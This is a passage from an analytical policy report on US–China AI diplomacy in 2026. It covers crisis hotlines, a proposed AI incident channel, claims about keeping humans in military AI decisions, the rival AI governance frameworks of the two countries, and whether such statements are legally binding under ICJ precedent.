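Christopher LaRoche made this criticism in more general terms in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that EconoTimes summarises. He cited Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication, but argued that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice. They also have no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

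### Lines that went unanswered

Even a well-designed channel is useful only if both sides answer it, and the record of US–China crisis communication is poor. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who did not take their calls. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China declined. Its defence ministry said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

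China has also used military contacts to show displeasure. It cancelled several sets of talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside more than a year later to restore them.

General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, did reach his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and again in January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not planning an attack. But the equipment seems to have mattered less than whether Chinese leaders wanted to talk. One common explanation for their reluctance is that they think a reliable hotline would let American ships and aircraft take more risks near China's coast.

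The Chinese list of September outcomes ends with a possible improvement, separate from the AI item: the two militaries will soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, called the Chinese statement "light on details". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the AP that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable. Neither AI passage explains whether an AI incident involving the armed forces would go through the AI channel or the military one.

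If the AI channel works as Bessent described it in November, it might avoid part of the problem that arose in 2001 and 2023, when the United States was asking China to explain or discuss something awkward. Under Bessent's version, the government whose model caused the incident places the call, so the government that answers gains information and gives up little. But a government that has just learned that one of its companies lost control of a model has reasons not to call, especially if it thinks the other side may never find out. The published texts do not oblige either side to report any particular incident, and making notification a duty would need much more drafting.

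Some analysts support a modest start even though these problems remain unsolved. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested that the two countries could begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hold them back, EconoTimes reports. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that a notification mechanism would set a precedent other countries might follow.

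Chan's approach seems reasonable for the problem LaRoche describes. Officials who have already discussed several minor incidents will know better what the other side considers serious, and may be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. The approach would help less when one side refuses to take a call. The defence telephone link was fifteen years old when China declined Austin's call, so lack of practice was not the main difficulty.

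### Did the November round take place?

The date of the next exchange is unclear. On 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting opened in Shenzhen, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for it. The Korea Times had taken the American deadline to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent said before that meeting that it would advance the dialogue.

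The two governments kept to both versions of the timetable if they count the presidents' conversation as the next exchange, since Bessent later reported an understanding from Shenzhen on the role of humans in military decisions. But neither government appears to have announced a working session like the one in New York by the end of the month, if that is what they meant. Officials could have met without publicity, but the November date was the only deadline in either text, and a government that had kept to it would normally want to say so.

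## Did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen to keep humans in military decisions?

They may well have, but the claim comes only from Bessent, an American official. Both sides report that the presidents discussed AI when they met on 19 November 2026, and each president spoke in favour of some limit on it. Neither government appears to have published any agreed wording. Nine days after the meeting, neither had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

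### Bessent's version and Xi's

On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the understanding was one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne quotes three descriptions he gave of it. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

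He introduced the last of these with "when it says", as if quoting a document, but that may only have been loose phrasing in an interview.

Xinhua published China's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), on the evening of the meeting. It reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout doesn't mention military operations or include any remarks by Trump on AI, although it does report his remarks on Taiwan and on the relationship in general. It uses the phrase "the two sides agreed" only once, about drawing up an action plan for the relationship, and not about AI.

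These accounts are compatible. Xi may have made his remark, Trump may have agreed, and Bessent may then have retold the exchange with military uses in mind. That would explain why Bessent's wording kept changing. Or officials may have negotiated something specific about military AI that China preferred not to publish. Bessent had already put human judgement on his own agenda for the AI dialogue nine days before the summit.

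The two presidents probably didn't work out a threshold such as "major" at their meeting. They met for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) and also had trade and Taiwan to discuss. Officials took about a year to produce the single Lima sentence. If Trump and Xi approved a threshold, their staff had almost certainly drafted it beforehand.

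Each side also had reasons to tell the story as it did. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that analysts thought Trump had gone to Shenzhen to bolster his standing after the Republicans lost control of Congress. It also found few tangible victories from the trip. American officials therefore had a strong reason to present a friendly exchange as an agreement. Chinese officials could present Xi as the leader calling for safety without committing to anything specific about China's armed forces.

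### What Trump said, and where "minimum guardrails" came from

The White House published a detailed fact sheet after the September visit, but it doesn't appear to have published a fact sheet or readout on the Trump–Xi talks in Shenzhen. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) promotes a Fox News interview that Trump gave from Shenzhen, and its title lists "Super Intelligence" among the subjects. The interview aired on the evening of 18 November in Washington, which was the morning of 19 November in Shenzhen. It probably came before the meeting, so it is unlikely to contain Trump's account of what he and Xi agreed.

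Some headlines after the meeting said that Trump and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to an interview Trump gave NBC afterwards. Trump said that he and Xi were both very interested in SI and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they had not discussed what that meant. Reuters also reported him saying that the two agreed guardrails were good. This is a weaker claim than the headlines suggest, because the two leaders could agree on that without choosing any guardrails.

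Trump's account is also a little hard to reconcile with Bessent's. A rule that no major operation starts without a human is a fairly definite guardrail, so if Trump had just agreed to it, he might have been expected to mention it when asked about guardrails. But he was speaking off the cuff, and he may have thought human involvement too obvious to need defining.

At a White House press conference on 20 November, Trump presented a joint declaration with Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, as "the result" of what he called a historic summit, according to Xinhua's *Trump calls trilateral summit with Xi, Putin one of most momentous* (2026). Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, also found little in Trump's announcement beyond a joint statement. So Trump seems to have given the military understanding little or no prominence on the day that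 Bessent called it a major achievement.

### The joint text that left it out

The three presidents had released their declaration in Shenzhen on the day of the Trump–Xi meeting. Xinhua published China's version in *Full text* (2026), and the White House posted the American version as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration has four points, on United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons. In the nuclear point, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue between their countries on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

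The declaration would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima commitment or add a broader one, but it mentions neither AI nor human control. This is only weak evidence about what Trump and Xi agreed between themselves, because Russia also had to accept the text and, by Sullivan's account, had opposed such language before. Still, the United States and China were able to publish agreed text that day, and it did not include the military understanding.

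### Has China confirmed or denied it?

It is unclear whether Beijing has responded to Bessent's account. If it hasn't, its silence is weak evidence about whether the account is accurate, given how it handled an earlier American claim. In September, the White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". When a journalist asked about the term, China's foreign ministry replied that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording (尊重美方的提法), without confirming or denying that Xi had agreed to the term.

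Such a reply has little downside for China. It avoids embarrassing Trump and lets Chinese officials keep using their own vocabulary. They could treat the military understanding the same way, whether or not Bessent described it accurately.

Xi's own sentence is better evidence of China's position, but it isn't much of a shift. Its wording is close to what the defence ministry said about weapons systems in 2023, though Xi applied it to AI as a whole and addressed it directly to the American president. He did not say the United States had accepted it.

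### How the scope differs from Lima

Bessent's descriptions and Xi's sentence all reach beyond nuclear weapons, but they ask different things of the humans involved.

| Statement | What it covers | What it asks for | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima sentence, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Human "control" | Both leaders, in both governments' texts |
| Bessent on military decisions | "any military decisions that SI makes" | Humans always "involved" | Both leaders, according to Bessent |
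| Bessent on autonomy | "major military actions" | SI not "autonomous" | Both leaders, according to Bessent |
| Bessent on launching operations | The launch of a "major military operation" | A human "involved" | Both sides, according to Bessent |
| Xi in the Chinese readout | AI in general | Human "control" | Xi, as something both countries should ensure |

A commitment covering all military action would be much broader than one covering only nuclear use. Very few people in either country could ever decide to use nuclear weapons, and no government has used them since 1945. Conventional operations are much more common, and armed forces have more reason to automate them because speed matters and a single mistake is less catastrophic. A commitment that included them could affect what the two militaries buy and how they train, which the Lima sentence did not.

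The change from "control" to "involved" has the opposite effect. Someone who controls an attack can direct it and, at least in principle, stop it, whereas someone can be involved merely by loading a list of targets or pressing a button to confirm a machine's recommendation. The Western nuclear powers used both words in their 2022 commitment, "control and involvement", so that involvement added to control, but Bessent's version mentions only involvement.

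Suppose a commander signs an order one morning allowing a group of armed drones to attack any radar they find inside a marked area during the next twelve hours. That night, one drone loses its radio link. Its software identifies a radar, and the drone destroys it without anyone having looked at the target.

The Lima sentence does not apply to this strike because the weapon is not nuclear. The commander complied with Bessent's wording about launching operations, since a human started the mission. Bessent's wording about "any military decisions" is more demanding. The commander chose the area and the type of target, but the software classified this object as a radar and fired on it. It is debatable whether the commander was involved in that decision by signing an order twelve hours earlier.

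The word "major" creates a different problem, because officials could measure importance by the size of the attacking force or by the consequences of the attack. If they went by size, the limit on autonomy would not apply to a drone strike on a single radar. It might apply if they went by consequences, since the radar could be part of the other country's early warning system for nuclear attack, and destroying it would then be among the most alarming things a drone could do.

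Xi's sentence would be the hardest to satisfy in this case, because the commander could not recall the drone after it lost its link. But neither Xi nor the readout defined "control", so a lawyer for either military could argue that the limits on where and when the drone could operate, and on what it could target, were enough.

Bessent's wording about launches is therefore very easy to comply with. A person switches on almost every weapon in use today. The wording would clearly exclude a system that starts a major attack on its own, for example by firing a salvo of missiles because its sensors reported an incoming strike. Excluding such systems is still worthwhile, because an automatic counterattack could start a war over a false alarm before anyone checked it.

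Bessent's understanding would also cover a nuclear strike, which is a major military operation, but with the weaker word. If that understanding replaced the Lima sentence, it would have loosened the nuclear commitment. There is no sign that either government intended this.

Even if Bessent reported the conversation accurately, the presidents may only have shared an opinion about how armed forces ought to behave. He said that humans "should" be involved and that SI "should not" be autonomous, but he did not report that either president had promised to issue an order, change a procedure or stop buying a weapon.

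### Chips and regulation in the same week

On Monday 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne reports that the measures also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power without importing hardware. Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called the company's second-tier AI chip, remained the most advanced that China could buy under licence. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own supply. Ng describes the restrictions as a source of fresh friction at the summit, along with the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Bessent said the presidents did not discuss the spying allegations.

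He also said the AI rivalry would not affect the understanding on military use. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

He is right that the two don't have to conflict. The United States can limit chip sales and still require an officer to authorise an attack, and China's public account of the meeting did not tie human control to the chip rules. But the two are harder to keep separate over time, because a military that fears falling behind has more reason to let machines act quickly and less reason to believe the other side's assurances. This may show first in cyberattacks, because software can carry them out very fast and it is unclear whether Bessent would count one as a major military operation.

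On the day of the meeting, Trump said he opposed strong rules intended to control SI and would not allow them, BigGo Finance reports. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. A government can refuse to regulate companies while restricting its own armed forces, so Trump's position need not contradict Bessent's understanding, which concerns only the armed forces. Xi's sentence is harder to reconcile with Trump's position, because keeping all AI under human control would presumably mean rules for the companies that build it.

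### The Miami meeting

As of early December, Trump and Xi expected to meet again in the middle of the month at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of 2026. If both governments want to confirm the understanding, they could put the same sentence in both readouts, as they did after Lima. They could also include it in the action plan they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up, which would give officials more room to define "major" and "involved".

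Trade may leave the presidents little time for this. AsiaOne reports that they still have to settle the reciprocal tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce that Ng says runs until 10 January 2027. Bessent said he was approaching the Miami meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

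## How far do the rival American and Chinese AI frameworks say the same thing?

If Trump and Xi want a sentence on AI for Miami, their officials can draw on plenty of published wording. Since 2023 both governments have issued AI frameworks addressed to the whole world, often within months of each other. In 2023 the United States promoted the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). In 2024 each country led a resolution through the UN General Assembly, the United States with *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) in March and China with the *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) in July. In July 2025 the White House released *America's AI Action Plan*, and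 China followed three days later with its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025).

The American and Chinese frameworks share a lot of vocabulary, but they often apply the same words to different people. Since 2025 the two governments have also disagreed openly about what international AI policy is for.

| Text | Who joined | Human control | Access and leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (US-led, 2023) | 47 states by November 2023, not China | Military use within a "human chain of command" | Not covered |
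| Global AI Governance Initiative (China, 2023) | No signatories | Developers keep AI "under human control" | "Equal rights" to AI, no "exclusive groups" |
| March 2024 resolution (US-led) | 123 co-sponsors, including China | "Human oversight" of automated decisions | "Equitable access" to benefits |
| July 2024 resolution (China-led) | Over 140 co-sponsors, including the US | Systems should be "human-centric" | "Equal opportunities", "non-discriminatory" business |
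| America's AI Action Plan (2025) | No signatories | Research on controlling AI | "Global dominance", chip export controls |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (China, 2025) | No signatories | "Safety and controllability" | "Remove technology barriers" |

### Military AI in 2023

The Political Declaration deals with how armed forces manage their own AI. Its endorsers undertake to carry out ten measures. Among other things, they should review the legality of their systems, have senior officials oversee the ones with the gravest consequences, train users not to trust their output too readily, and put in place safeguards such as the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways.

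No measure requires a person to approve each attack, and the text takes autonomy to mean that a system operates "without further human intervention after activation". A drone that loses its radio link and then destroys a radar might therefore be acceptable if it had a well-defined use and had passed its tests, even though its commander could no longer switch it off.

China's Initiative has a single sentence on military AI, which calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to be "prudent and responsible". Its words on human control come later, in a passage about research and development, and are addressed to the organisations that build AI. Both governments wrote about human responsibility for AI in 2023, but the American text was about officers and the Chinese text was about developers.

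Chinese officials have since used that wording more widely. In Shenzhen, Xi repeated the Initiative's clause on human control to Trump word for word, at least in the official English. The Initiative also came out before the defence ministry used "prudent and responsible", the phrase that later appeared in the Lima readout.

China never endorsed the Political Declaration. The US military's news service reported that 47 states had endorsed it (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*), but neither China nor Russia was on the list of endorsers when it opened. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggests that the two countries may have objected more to who wrote the declaration than to its contents.

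In February 2023, China and the United States were among more than 60 countries that signed a softer "call to action" on military AI at a conference in The Hague. The United States also put forward its own framework there, while China recommended working through the United Nations, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. The first version of the American framework contained a clause on human control of nuclear weapons, as the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* reported. China did not join even after American officials removed the clause, so it cannot have been the only obstacle.

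China's UN ambassador sent the Initiative to the secretary-general in the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), but China did not ask anyone to sign it. Comparing the number of supporters of the two 2023 texts would therefore be meaningless.

### The UN resolutions of 2024

The two General Assembly resolutions come closest to a shared position. The Assembly adopted the American one without a vote on 21 March 2024, according to its record. ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* that China was among the 123 co-sponsors. The Assembly adopted the Chinese one unanimously on 1 July. Razdan, in the South China Morning Post, counted more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. Neither country is on the first list of sponsors printed with the other's draft, so each joined later.

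The Chinese resolution borrows heavily from the American one. Both begin their operative part by resolving to bridge the "digital divides between and within countries". The Chinese text cites the American resolution and reuses most of its definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, including that systems be human-centric, reliable, explainable and ethical, but omits the requirement that they preserve privacy.

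The Chinese text is also weaker on human rights. Both texts call for respect for human rights, but only the American one calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The American text also encourages testing before deployment and the reporting of AI incidents by users and outsiders. Its "human oversight" means measures such as reviewing automated decisions, for example when a computer rejects someone's loan application.

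The main Chinese addition is a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The resolution's paragraph on this does not mention chips, and American officials presumably thought it was compatible with controls imposed for national security. But when the Assembly adopted the text, Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, said that US chip sanctions did not fit the principle of an inclusive business environment and urged Washington to lift them, as China Daily reported in *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024). The United States had co-sponsored the resolution but did not change its policy.

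Both resolutions are also limited to non-military AI. China and the United States can co-sponsor each other's texts on schools, hospitals and digital access without agreeing on anything about weapons, so their co-sponsorship is poor evidence of how they would handle a commitment like the one in Lima. It is more relevant to the incident channel, because the American resolution had already encouraged people to report AI incidents, though not between governments.

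### The action plans of July 2025

By the following summer a new US administration had taken office, and its global AI policy had a different purpose. The American plan's official introduction begins by saying the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan's international chapter, archived in full as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), proposes exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". It also calls for tighter chip controls, and for tariffs and other pressure on allies that undercut them. Another part is headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies".

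China's plan describes AI as an "international public good" and calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". It supports helping developing countries build their own AI industries. It doesn't mention the United States or state any ambition to lead.

The contrast partly reflects the two plans' different audiences. As the Atlantic Council notes in *Reading between the lines*, the American plan is broad and covers domestic industry, and the people at its launch were mostly from US industry and government. China's plan is narrower, deals with international governance, and was presented by Premier Li Qiang to an international conference. China has also said in other documents that it wants to lead, notably in a 2017 national plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

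The plans are closer on safety than their introductions suggest. The American plan concedes that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and proposes research on interpreting and controlling them. It also proposes testing advanced models for their potential use in cyberattacks or in making weapons of mass destruction. China's plan includes a system for testing AI risks, more research on interpretability, and preparations for emergencies.

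But the Americans planned to do most of this at home or with allies. Their measures for AI incidents rely on US agencies and companies, whereas China's plan promotes international information sharing and "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". The American evaluations also include checking Chinese models for censorship, Communist Party talking points and hidden backdoors.

The sharpest disagreement is over the United Nations. China's 2023 Initiative supported discussions within the UN on a new international institution to govern AI, and its 2025 plan calls the UN "the main channel" for governing digital technology. The American plan criticizes the UN and other bodies for producing "burdensome regulations" and "vague 'codes of conduct'", some under the influence of Chinese companies. According to *The US aims to win the AI race*, in Tech Policy Press, the plan seems to object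 more to the regulations than to the Chinese influence. If so, the United States would object to UN governance even if China were not involved.

The disagreement has continued as the UN has set up its own AI institutions. In August 2025 the UN created a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue, both of which the Chinese plan had endorsed. It held the first dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. A month earlier Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, had called the UN's goal of helping every country build its own AI "backward and counterproductive" (Helberg, 2026, *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*).

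### Two memberships in 2026

Li had also proposed a world AI organisation at the 2025 conference. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. People's Daily's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aims as cooperation, global governance, and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Xinhua reported that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. China's foreign ministry said that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation with developing countries.

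The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the supply chains behind advanced AI. It began with seven countries in December 2025 and had 25 signatories by August 2026. In June, 35 countries also signed the looser *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which uses the phrases "trusted partnership" and "mutual prosperity". MLex, in *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), summarised the joint statement as a commitment to growth over strict regulation.

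That August the State Department drafted a letter warning those 35 countries against "duplicative initiatives" and telling them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It had not yet sent the letter, and it is unclear whether it has since. ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) notes that the draft names neither China nor WAICO, although there is little doubt about its target. Kazakhstan had joined both groups, and a US official said that countries could not straddle the two, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026). Chinese state media called the American approach coercive (Qi and Yin, 2026, *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*).

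Countries moved between the two camps more freely in 2024. Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were on the initial sponsor lists of both UN resolutions, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have minded.

### Who signed the summit declarations

Other governments have hosted two series of summits, one on military AI and one on AI in general. The two countries' record of signing the main declarations is uneven:

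- The Hague, February 2023, on military AI: both signed.
- Bletchley Park, November 2023, on AI safety: both signed, along with most of the other leading AI countries.
- Seoul, September 2024, on military AI: the United States endorsed the text and China did not.
- Paris, February 2025, on AI in general: China signed and the United States did not.
- A Coruña, February 2026, on military AI: neither signed.
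- New Delhi, February 2026, on AI in general: both signed.

Within three years, support for the wider declarations on military AI fell from both countries to one, and then to neither. The Lima sentence and Bessent's account of Shenzhen came during this decline, whereas we would expect support to have risen if the wider declarations were leading to bilateral ones.

On AI in general, the United States stopped signing joint declarations, then signed a rather different one in New Delhi. In Paris, Vice President J. D. Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", as Kratsios recalled in his *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The New Delhi declaration suited that aim better than the Bletchley declaration, which was about the dangers of advanced models. One of the New Delhi text's seven pillars covers security and trust, and most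 of the others concern access, growth, science and skills. MeriTalk lists Iran and Russia among the other signatories, which suggests that the text committed its signatories to little.

China has emphasised development and equal access since 2023, so the change in American priorities made it easier to agree on a common text. But the Trump administration signed without softening its view of international regulation. At the same summit, its delegation promoted American exports and rejected global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

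### Common floor or recruiting pitch?

Both governments publicly accept that AI should be safe, that someone should test it, and that people should stay in charge of it. An optimist would see this overlap as a shared minimum from which negotiators can start a mirrored declaration. A more cynical explanation is that the texts resemble each other because both governments are competing to win over third countries, and so use the words those countries like to hear.

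In 2024 the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's text, giving a rival a diplomatic success. This seems to be the best evidence for a floor, but it fits the cynical explanation about as well. More than two dozen countries, many in Africa and Asia, were already sponsoring the Chinese text when the United States joined. Staying off the list would have annoyed governments that Washington wanted on its side, and Beijing had a similar reason to support the American text.

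Both governments use the word "sovereignty" to court countries that worry about depending on foreigners, and each presents its own technology as the answer. At the New Delhi summit, the White House offered countries "real AI sovereignty" together with American technology. Five months later, a Chinese position paper promised respect for "digital sovereignty", meaning each country's right to choose its own path. China can make its offer without much diplomacy because its companies release models that anyone can download. *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (Chatham House, 2025) argues that such models appeal to countries that want more control than a contract with an American provider would give them.

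The desire to recruit other countries explains the wording about benefits and access well, and also why the United States dropped the nuclear clause from its military declaration. It is a less convincing explanation for the promise of human control over nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons may welcome that promise, but it gives them no chips, models or training, and China could have kept their goodwill without accepting the Lima sentence.

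The two frameworks seem to have some common ground, but not much. Both governments endorse testing and some form of human responsibility, and both have planned for AI emergencies. This probably helped the officials who negotiated the September 2026 dialogue and incident channel somewhat, since neither side had to persuade the other that AI accidents were worth discussing.

The common ground between the two global frameworks doesn't predict which bilateral declarations will succeed. China declined the Seoul text, which included a nuclear clause, so the multilateral texts showed no shared position on nuclear control in autumn 2024. Yet the two governments agreed on the issue in Lima two months later. Conversely, agreement in 2024 on a "non-discriminatory" business environment led to no agreement on chips. Direct bargaining between the two governments seems to matter more than whether their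 global frameworks match.

### Evidence that would separate the two

A government that uses a phrase mainly to attract supporters is likely to drop or reinterpret it when honoring it conflicts with its interests. Fu's remark about chips was a small test of this. The United States kept its controls, which suggests that it had never accepted the Chinese meaning of the sentence. China's proposal for mutual recognition of safety assessments could provide a comparable test. If Chinese officials made that offer to the United States in the AI dialogue, and gave American evaluators enough access to judge the results, it would be hard to dismiss as a pitch to developing countries. If they offered it only to WAICO members, it would look more like an attempt to attract supporters.

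If the two frameworks rest on shared principles, a country such as Kazakhstan should be able to belong to both. Excluding Kazakhstan from Pax Silica would suggest that the United States cares more about loyalty than about those principles, although it might have a practical reason, such as fear that chips would leak to China. The evidence would be stronger if the United States also barred Kazakhstan from work that involved no sensitive technology, such as work on testing standards.

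Military orders would be more persuasive evidence than either, since an army's internal rules give other countries little reason to join a coalition. States that endorsed the Political Declaration agreed to publish appropriate information about how they carry it out. If China published rules requiring similar training, testing and oversight, without joining the American declaration, this would be good evidence that the two governments had converged on substance.

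Comparing vocabulary will be less useful from now on, because the State Department has extended the term "super intelligence" to its emails, speeches, websites and official titles, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026).

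## Do such statements bind either government in law?

The Lima sentence almost certainly doesn't bind either government in law. The September 2026 promise to establish an incident channel comes closer, but probably isn't binding either. If it were binding, the two governments would have to set up the channel, but they wouldn't have to report any particular incident through it.

International lawyers ask whether the governments intended to take on a legal obligation. They look for that intention in the text's wording and the circumstances in which the governments issued it, and the text's title has little bearing on the answer.

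### When a communiqué is a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A treaty can consist of one document or several related ones. China is a party to the convention. The United States isn't, but it accepts most of the convention's rules as customary law.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, has applied this test to several documents that look more like press releases than treaties. In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels and discussed a dispute over rights to the Aegean seabed. They gave the press an unsigned joint communiqué recording that they had "decided" that the ICJ should resolve the dispute. Greece sued the next year, arguing that the communiqué entitled it to do so without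 further consent from Turkey.

The International Court of Justice (1978) knew of no rule that stops a joint communiqué from being a binding agreement, so it examined the terms and background of the one the Greek and Turkish prime ministers issued in Brussels. It found that they had made no immediate commitment to let one country bring their dispute to court alone. Turkey had previously offered only to go to court jointly, after the two governments had negotiated a special agreement defining the questions. In Brussels the prime ministers brought forward a meeting of experts on the seabed, which would have been odd if either country could already sue. Greek diplomats themselves later described a special agreement as "necessary". The Court left open whether the communiqué had any other legal effect.

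Bahrain made a similar argument before the ICJ and lost. In December 1990, the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia signed minutes of their talks on a dispute over islands, shoals and a maritime boundary. The minutes reaffirmed earlier commitments, extended the Saudi king's mediation until May 1991, and provided that the parties could then go to the ICJ. When Qatar did so, Bahrain's foreign minister stated that he had never thought he was signing a legally binding agreement, and that Bahrain's constitution would not have allowed him to sign one.

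In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions* (1994), the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a treaty because they listed commitments the governments had accepted, rather than just summarizing a discussion. The Court reached this conclusion regardless of what Bahrain's minister had privately intended when he signed, and even though Qatar had waited six months before applying to register the minutes with the UN.

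A minister can therefore conclude a treaty without meaning to. The foreign ministers signed their text and set out what would happen and when, while the prime ministers in Brussels left essential terms to later talks. The verb alone doesn't determine whether a text is binding, since the prime ministers "decided" and the foreign ministers "agreed".

The closest precedent for a pair of readouts is Bolivia v. Chile (International Court of Justice, 2018), in which landlocked Bolivia asked the Court to declare that Chile had to negotiate over giving it sovereign access to the sea. Bolivia relied partly on two communiqués that the two foreign ministers issued separately on the same day in November 1986, each announcing a meeting the following April. The Court noted that these were separate documents with different wording and that neither mentioned sovereign access to the sea. It found no sign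 that Chile had accepted an obligation to negotiate. The Court also classed a 1975 declaration signed by both presidents as political, because its language was mostly about fraternity and continuing a dialogue.

In the same judgment, the Court described how two documents usually form a treaty. One government sends a note proposing an agreement, and the other replies with a note that repeats the wording and accepts it. Matching wording therefore helps to show a treaty, but there must also be evidence that both governments meant to be bound.

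### Promises that bind without a partner

A government can also bind itself through statements it makes on its own. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand brought cases against France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, French officials said in several statements that those tests would end. In June 1974 the president's office announced that France would be in a position to move to underground testing after that summer's series. France also told New Zealand in a note that the summer tests would be the last of their kind "in the normal course of events". In July the president told a press conference that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. In October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone pointed out that his statement lacked the qualification in the note to New Zealand, he confirmed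 this.

The International Court of Justice (1974) held that a public statement is binding if the government making it intends to be bound, whether or not any other state replies or gives something in return. It considered the French statements as a whole and found that they met this standard. Australia's attorney-general had taken the opposite view, telling the Senate in September that the statements gave Australia no legal protection.

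The Court had reason to welcome this conclusion, which let it avoid ruling on whether the tests were illegal. *Word Made Law*, a journal article on the decision, suggests that the nuclear powers might well have ignored a ruling against them.

The judges were more cautious in a later International Court of Justice case, *Frontier Dispute* (1986), where they held that a remark by Mali's head of state did not bind Mali. He had told a news agency in 1975 that his government would comply with an African mediation commission's decision even if it put the frontier with Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) through Bamako, Mali's capital. Mali and Upper Volta could have made an ordinary reciprocal agreement, whereas France, in the earlier case, could hardly have signed a settlement with Australia without weakening its claim that the tests were lawful.

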